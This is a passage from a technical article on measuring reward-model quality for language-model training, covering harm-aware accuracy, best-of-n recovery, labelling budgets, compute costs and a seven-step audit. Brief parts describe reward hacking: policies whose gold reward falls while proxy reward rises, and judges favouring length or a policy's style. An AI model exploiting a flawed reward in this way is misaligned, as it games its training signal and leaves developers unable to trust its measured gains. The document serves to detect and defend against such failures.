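| A common bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful, because the policy may stall on it |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Benign, unless the answer is the best one |
| An answer that the policy almost never gives gets a wrong score | Benign |
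| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | Beneficial |

The fourth row applies only to limited training. The probability that the paper's theorem allows for such an answer shrinks exponentially as training continues. The row therefore doesn't contradict the earlier example in which nonsense grew from 0.1% to 84% of answers.

Stalling also affects the design of rule-checked rewards. The researchers trained Qwen3 1.7B on prompts with two formatting requirements. In one set, the answer had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. When each requirement earned half a point, the policy learned only the easier one in every run. When the answer had to meet both to earn anything, the policy learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Partial credit did worse at teaching the harder requirement even though it can carry more information,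 up to 1.58 bits per answer compared with 1 bit for all-or-nothing scoring. Both schemes worked when the policy initially met the two requirements about equally often.

### Harm-aware accuracy

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* turns this analysis into a measure called harm-aware accuracy. A test example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and one or more rejected answers. The reward model gets credit if

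highest score of a rejected answer < max(score of the preferred answer, V̄),

where V̄ is the average score of answers sampled from the policy that the developer intends to train. Harm-aware accuracy is the share of examples that meet this condition.

Suppose a reward model scores the preferred answer 1 and the rejected one 2. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. If the policy's own answers average 3, harm-aware accuracy does not count it, because training would move the policy away from both answers. If they average 1.5, both measures count it as an error. Harm-aware accuracy is never lower than ordinary accuracy, because it counts only some of the same errors. It takes a little more compute, since it requires sampling and scoring the policy's answers (ten per prompt in the paper).

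The measure was tested by training four language models with 13 reward models each, using ArmoRM as the gold reward. The table below, calculated from the published results, gives the Spearman correlation between each measure and the rise in gold reward. Regret is the share of the best available gain that a developer would lose by picking the reward model that scores highest on a given measure.

| Starting policy | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Regret, accuracy | Regret, harm-aware |
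|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 1B, fine-tuned | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy was clearly better for the two Llama models and made little difference for the others. For Qwen, it was identical to ordinary accuracy for 10 of the 13 reward models. Qwen had not been trained to follow instructions, so its own answers probably scored too low for V̄ to matter.

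Every correlation the researchers calculated was below 0.4. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 0.8, so even the best result is compatible with no relationship. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently improve the predictions. Measuring accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts instead of the training prompts made the predictions much worse, with negative correlations. The researchers suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the gold reward.

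The effect of a reward model can depend heavily on the policy it is used to train. InternLM2 1.8B, a small reward model, was the best of the 13 for OLMo, raising the gold reward by 0.28. For Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, it lowered the gold reward by 1.95, while the other 12 all raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT-4 judge preferred the resulting Llama policy to the original model in fewer than 1% of comparisons. The reward model's harm-aware accuracy was nearly the same for the two policies, at 85.4% for OLMo and 85.0% for Llama.

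## Which measurements fit which use, and what do they cost?

No measurement described so far reliably predicts which reward model will train the best policy, and a full outcome test of every candidate is expensive. Cheaper measurements can still rule out bad candidates if they match how the developer will use the scores.

| Use | Measurement | Labels needed | What it may not detect |
|---|---|---|---|
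| Best-of-n | Recovery and within-prompt accuracy | Ratings of several answers per prompt | Absurd answers that appear only at larger n |
| Policy-gradient training | Harm-aware accuracy and reward variance, then a short training run | Preference pairs, plus unlabelled answers from the policy | Errors on answers that the policy gives only late in training |
| Ranking whole models | Correlation between the judge's ranking of models and the human ranking | Human votes on many pairs of models | Bias for or against a style that none of the tested models has |
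| Filtering training data | Average gold reward of the examples kept | Ratings that are comparable across prompts | Loss of whole topics or of hard prompts |
| Judging without trusted labels | Total-variation mutual information between two judgements | None, but two independent judgements of each item | Errors that both judgements share |

Accuracy and reward variance are both worth measuring for policy-gradient training, because in experiments by Razin and colleagues the two together predicted the gain in gold reward better than either alone.

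Ranking whole models needs its own measurement because judges with similar accuracy on single answers can differ greatly in how well they rank models. In the PPE results of Frick and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with human votes on 67.3% of pairs with one judging prompt, and its ranking of 20 language models had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. With another prompt, its accuracy was 65.3%, but the correlation fell to 0.85.

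A developer who filters training data keeps the highest-scoring examples from a pool that covers many prompts, so pooled correlation is relevant. At the pooled correlation of 0.47 in Landesberg's main study, keeping the top 10% of examples would raise the average gold reward by about 0.82 standard deviations if scores and gold rewards are jointly normal. But most of that correlation came from differences between prompts, so the filter would mainly keep examples from easy prompts. If the developer wants the best answer to every prompt, the task is best-of-n instead.

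Two judges that both prefer long answers will predict each other well, whether or not long answers are better. So when no trusted labels exist, even a few dozen labelled pairs are worth collecting.

### How much agreement does best-of-n need?

Landesberg estimated how much agreement a judge needs to achieve a given recovery when choosing among four answers. In the accuracy column, each tied score counts as half right.

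| Target recovery | Within-prompt correlation needed | Pairwise accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.17 | 54% |
| 50% | 0.42 | 60% |
| 75% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 90% | 0.92 | 76% |

Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. The first row looks optimistic, since the judge in the main study had a correlation of 0.27 but recovered only 21.0%.

The targets also don't carry over to other data. On 300 RewardBench 2 prompts, a within-prompt correlation of 0.63 came with 86.7% recovery. On 300 HelpSteer2 prompts, each with two answers, a correlation of 0.62 came with 49.5% recovery. A developer who has ratings for every answer should calculate recovery directly.

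### What human labels buy

A developer with a fixed number of human comparisons can use them on more prompts or on more answers to each prompt. Wen and colleagues simulated this choice. Their simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry formula, scaled so that a rater picked the answer with the higher gold reward 88% of the time when the two rewards differed by one point. The researchers used a sorting algorithm to choose which answers to compare.

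For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the outcome better when each prompt had more answers and the total number of comparisons stayed the same. On a small budget, this benefit shrank quickly as the number of answers grew. For PPO, more answers per prompt gave no significant advantage.

The benefit probably comes from sorting, because a rater can rank five answers with at most seven comparisons, and the ranking gives the order of all ten pairs. With 3,500 comparisons, a developer could test a reward model on 3,500 pairs from 3,500 prompts, or on 5,000 pairs from 500 prompts. But the ten pairs for one prompt share the same five answers, and one mistake by a rater can put several pairs in the wrong order, so they give less evidence about the reward model than ten independent pairs would.

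The number of labelled prompts largely determines the margin of error. Landesberg estimated recovery using the judge's scores for all 5,000 prompts but gold labels for only a random share of them.

| Prompts with labels | Estimated recovery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 18.8% to 23.2% |
| About 2,500 | 20.0% | 17.0% to 23.0% |
| About 1,250 | 22.2% | 18.1% to 26.2% |
| About 500 | 23.2% | 17.3% to 29.1% |

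Labels for 500 prompts (2,000 answers) are enough to show that this judge is weak, but not to distinguish it from one a few points better. Choosing the prompts at random worked better than concentrating on those where the judge's top two scores were close, which multiplied the variance of the estimates by 1.2 to 2.

### What computation costs

Measurements that use the policy's own answers take much less compute than training. For harm-aware accuracy, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts, and all 13 reward models could score the same 5,000 answers. A single training run in that study generated about 78,000 answers and also updated the policy. Reward variance can use the same samples and needs no labels.

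A language model judge costs more to run than a small scalar model. In Landesberg's tests, scoring four answers separately took about 2,000 tokens per prompt with GPT-4.1-mini and 4,500 with GPT-5. Comparing all six pairs of answers took about 4,800 tokens with GPT-4.1-mini and 9,300 with GPT-5.

Reported times for a full training run vary widely, even for models much smaller than today's leading ones. PPO took 12 to 18 hours on two GPUs in *A Long Way to Go*, or 24 to 36 GPU-hours, and 13 to 14 hours on eight GPUs in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024), or 104 to 112 GPU-hours. A short run can take far less compute. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), PPO on 5,000 prompts took ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, or 1.3 GPU-hours. Training the reward model took six hours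 on the same machine.

The compute required grows in proportion to the number of reward models tested. Testing 13 reward models on one policy, with three runs each, takes 39 runs, or roughly 900 to 1,400 GPU-hours at 24 to 36 GPU-hours per run. Human evaluation adds to the cost. Frick and colleagues collected about 2,000 votes per policy to get a margin of error of ten Arena points, and they limited their test to nine reward models because of the cost.

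### An audit in seven steps

A sensible audit starts with the measurements that take the fewest resources, so that few candidates reach the more demanding ones. The sample sizes below are suggestions based on the studies above.

1. Sample 32 answers to each of about 500 prompts from the policy that the reward model will train or select for. These answers don't reliably make accuracy more predictive, but reward variance depends on the policy, and best-of-n will have to choose between answers like these.

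2. Have people rank five of the answers to each prompt, picked at random, which takes at most 3,500 comparisons. Give some prompts to two raters. Stop if the raters agree with each other hardly more often than chance, because these labels cannot show whether any reward model is good.

3. Calculate within-prompt accuracy and the share of tied scores. If accuracy is near or below 50%, go straight to step 5 to find out whether a repair is possible. If a judge produces many ties, have it score the leading answers again. In a simulation by Landesberg, rescoring only the top two answers when their scores were close raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.0%, with 7.7 judge calls per prompt. Scoring every answer five times took 20 calls and reached 51.4%.

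4. For policy-gradient training, check the reward variance on each prompt. Stop if most prompts have the same score for all 32 answers. With a generative judge, score some answers twice. Stop if two scores for the same answer differ as much as scores for different answers, because the variance is then mostly noise. A small but reliable spread is not a reason to stop if the training algorithm normalises scores within each group.

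5. Compare the raw scores with recalibrated ones. Fit the recalibration on half of the labelled prompts and calculate the Bradley–Terry loss of both versions on the other half, which avoids the upward bias of direct estimates of mutual information. Try a single multiplier first, then a curve, then a separate curve for each type of prompt. If the loss drops a lot, the raw scores were wasting information, so repeat step 3 with the repaired scores. Stop if the best version still has a loss of about 0.69, the same as guessing. Testing on separate prompts is essential, because recalibration can also make a judge worse, as it did in one of Landesberg's tests.

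6. Run best-of-n with n = 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and measure the gold reward of the chosen answers. Stop if it falls as n grows. Frick and colleagues saw this happen with many reward models on coding problems. If no program can check the answers, raters can compare the answer chosen from four with the one chosen from all 32. The two choices will be the same for about one prompt in eight, which leaves some 440 comparisons and a margin of error of about five points. Stop if the choice from 32 wins less than half of them. A developer who plans to use only best-of-n, with n no higher than 32, can finish here.

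7. Use the two or three best candidates for short training runs, repeat each run with different random seeds, and measure the gold reward at several points. Reject a candidate if the gold reward falls while the proxy reward rises.

Larger values of n in step 6 would make the test harder, but the number of answers to score rises quickly. The best-of-1,280 experiment by Wen and colleagues needed about 35 million scored answers for ten reward models.

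InternLM2 1.8B, the reward model that ruined one of the policies in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, shows why step 7 is necessary. At 82.8%, it was more accurate than seven of the other 12 reward models, none of which did such damage. One run isn't enough, though. On a second set of prompts, InternLM2 1.8B lowered the same policy's gold reward by an average of 0.69 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.92, so a single run might have looked harmless.

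The audit is better for rejecting reward models than for ranking the ones that pass. A difference of a few points in accuracy is not a good reason to prefer one passing model over another.

### How developers can game each measurement

A measurement becomes less useful once reward model developers optimize for it. The simplest way to raise pairwise accuracy is to train on the test pairs or close copies of them. Malik and colleagues mostly used unpublished prompts, which protect a benchmark only until its release. Frick and colleagues can refresh PPE's human votes at any time. A developer choosing a reward model can protect its evaluation better by keeping its own labelled pairs private.

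Landesberg found that correlation and recovery both rise when a test includes bad answers that are easy to reject. Whoever runs the test, not the reward model's developer, should therefore pick the answers.

A judge could match the human ranking of whole models perfectly by recognising which model wrote each answer and scoring it by that model's reputation. But it could not choose between two answers from the same model. Adding new models to the test would reveal that the judge relies on reputation.

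Mutual information ignores the order of the scores, so it can be high even when choosing the highest-scoring answer works badly. Suppose the whole-number part of a score is the answer's length, and the decimals encode a good judge's verdict. The score contains everything in the verdict, but best-of-n will still pick the longest answer. Counting only the information that a rule favouring higher scores can use prevents this problem.

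Multiplying every score by ten raises reward variance a hundredfold. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation over all prompts and answers, as Razin and colleagues did, removes the effect of scale. But a developer can still raise the measured variance to its maximum of 1 by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores, because all the remaining variance then lies among answers to the same prompt. This doesn't change how the reward model ranks the answers to each prompt.

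A reward model could do well on harm-aware accuracy by giving high scores to anything in the policy's style. Rejected answers written by other models would then nearly always score below the policy's average, so the reward model would get credit for nearly all of those pairs, even the ones it ranked wrongly. Testing on pairs from the policy itself removes most of this advantage. The fidelity score has a different weakness, since a judge can learn to imitate the reasons the grading model would give.

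Outcome tests are harder to game, but developers can still game those that use a simulated gold reward. If the gold reward is a public reward model such as ArmoRM, a developer can train a proxy to copy it, including its flaws. Policies trained with the copy would then get high gold rewards without necessarily giving answers that people prefer. Human votes on the policies' answers would reveal this problem.
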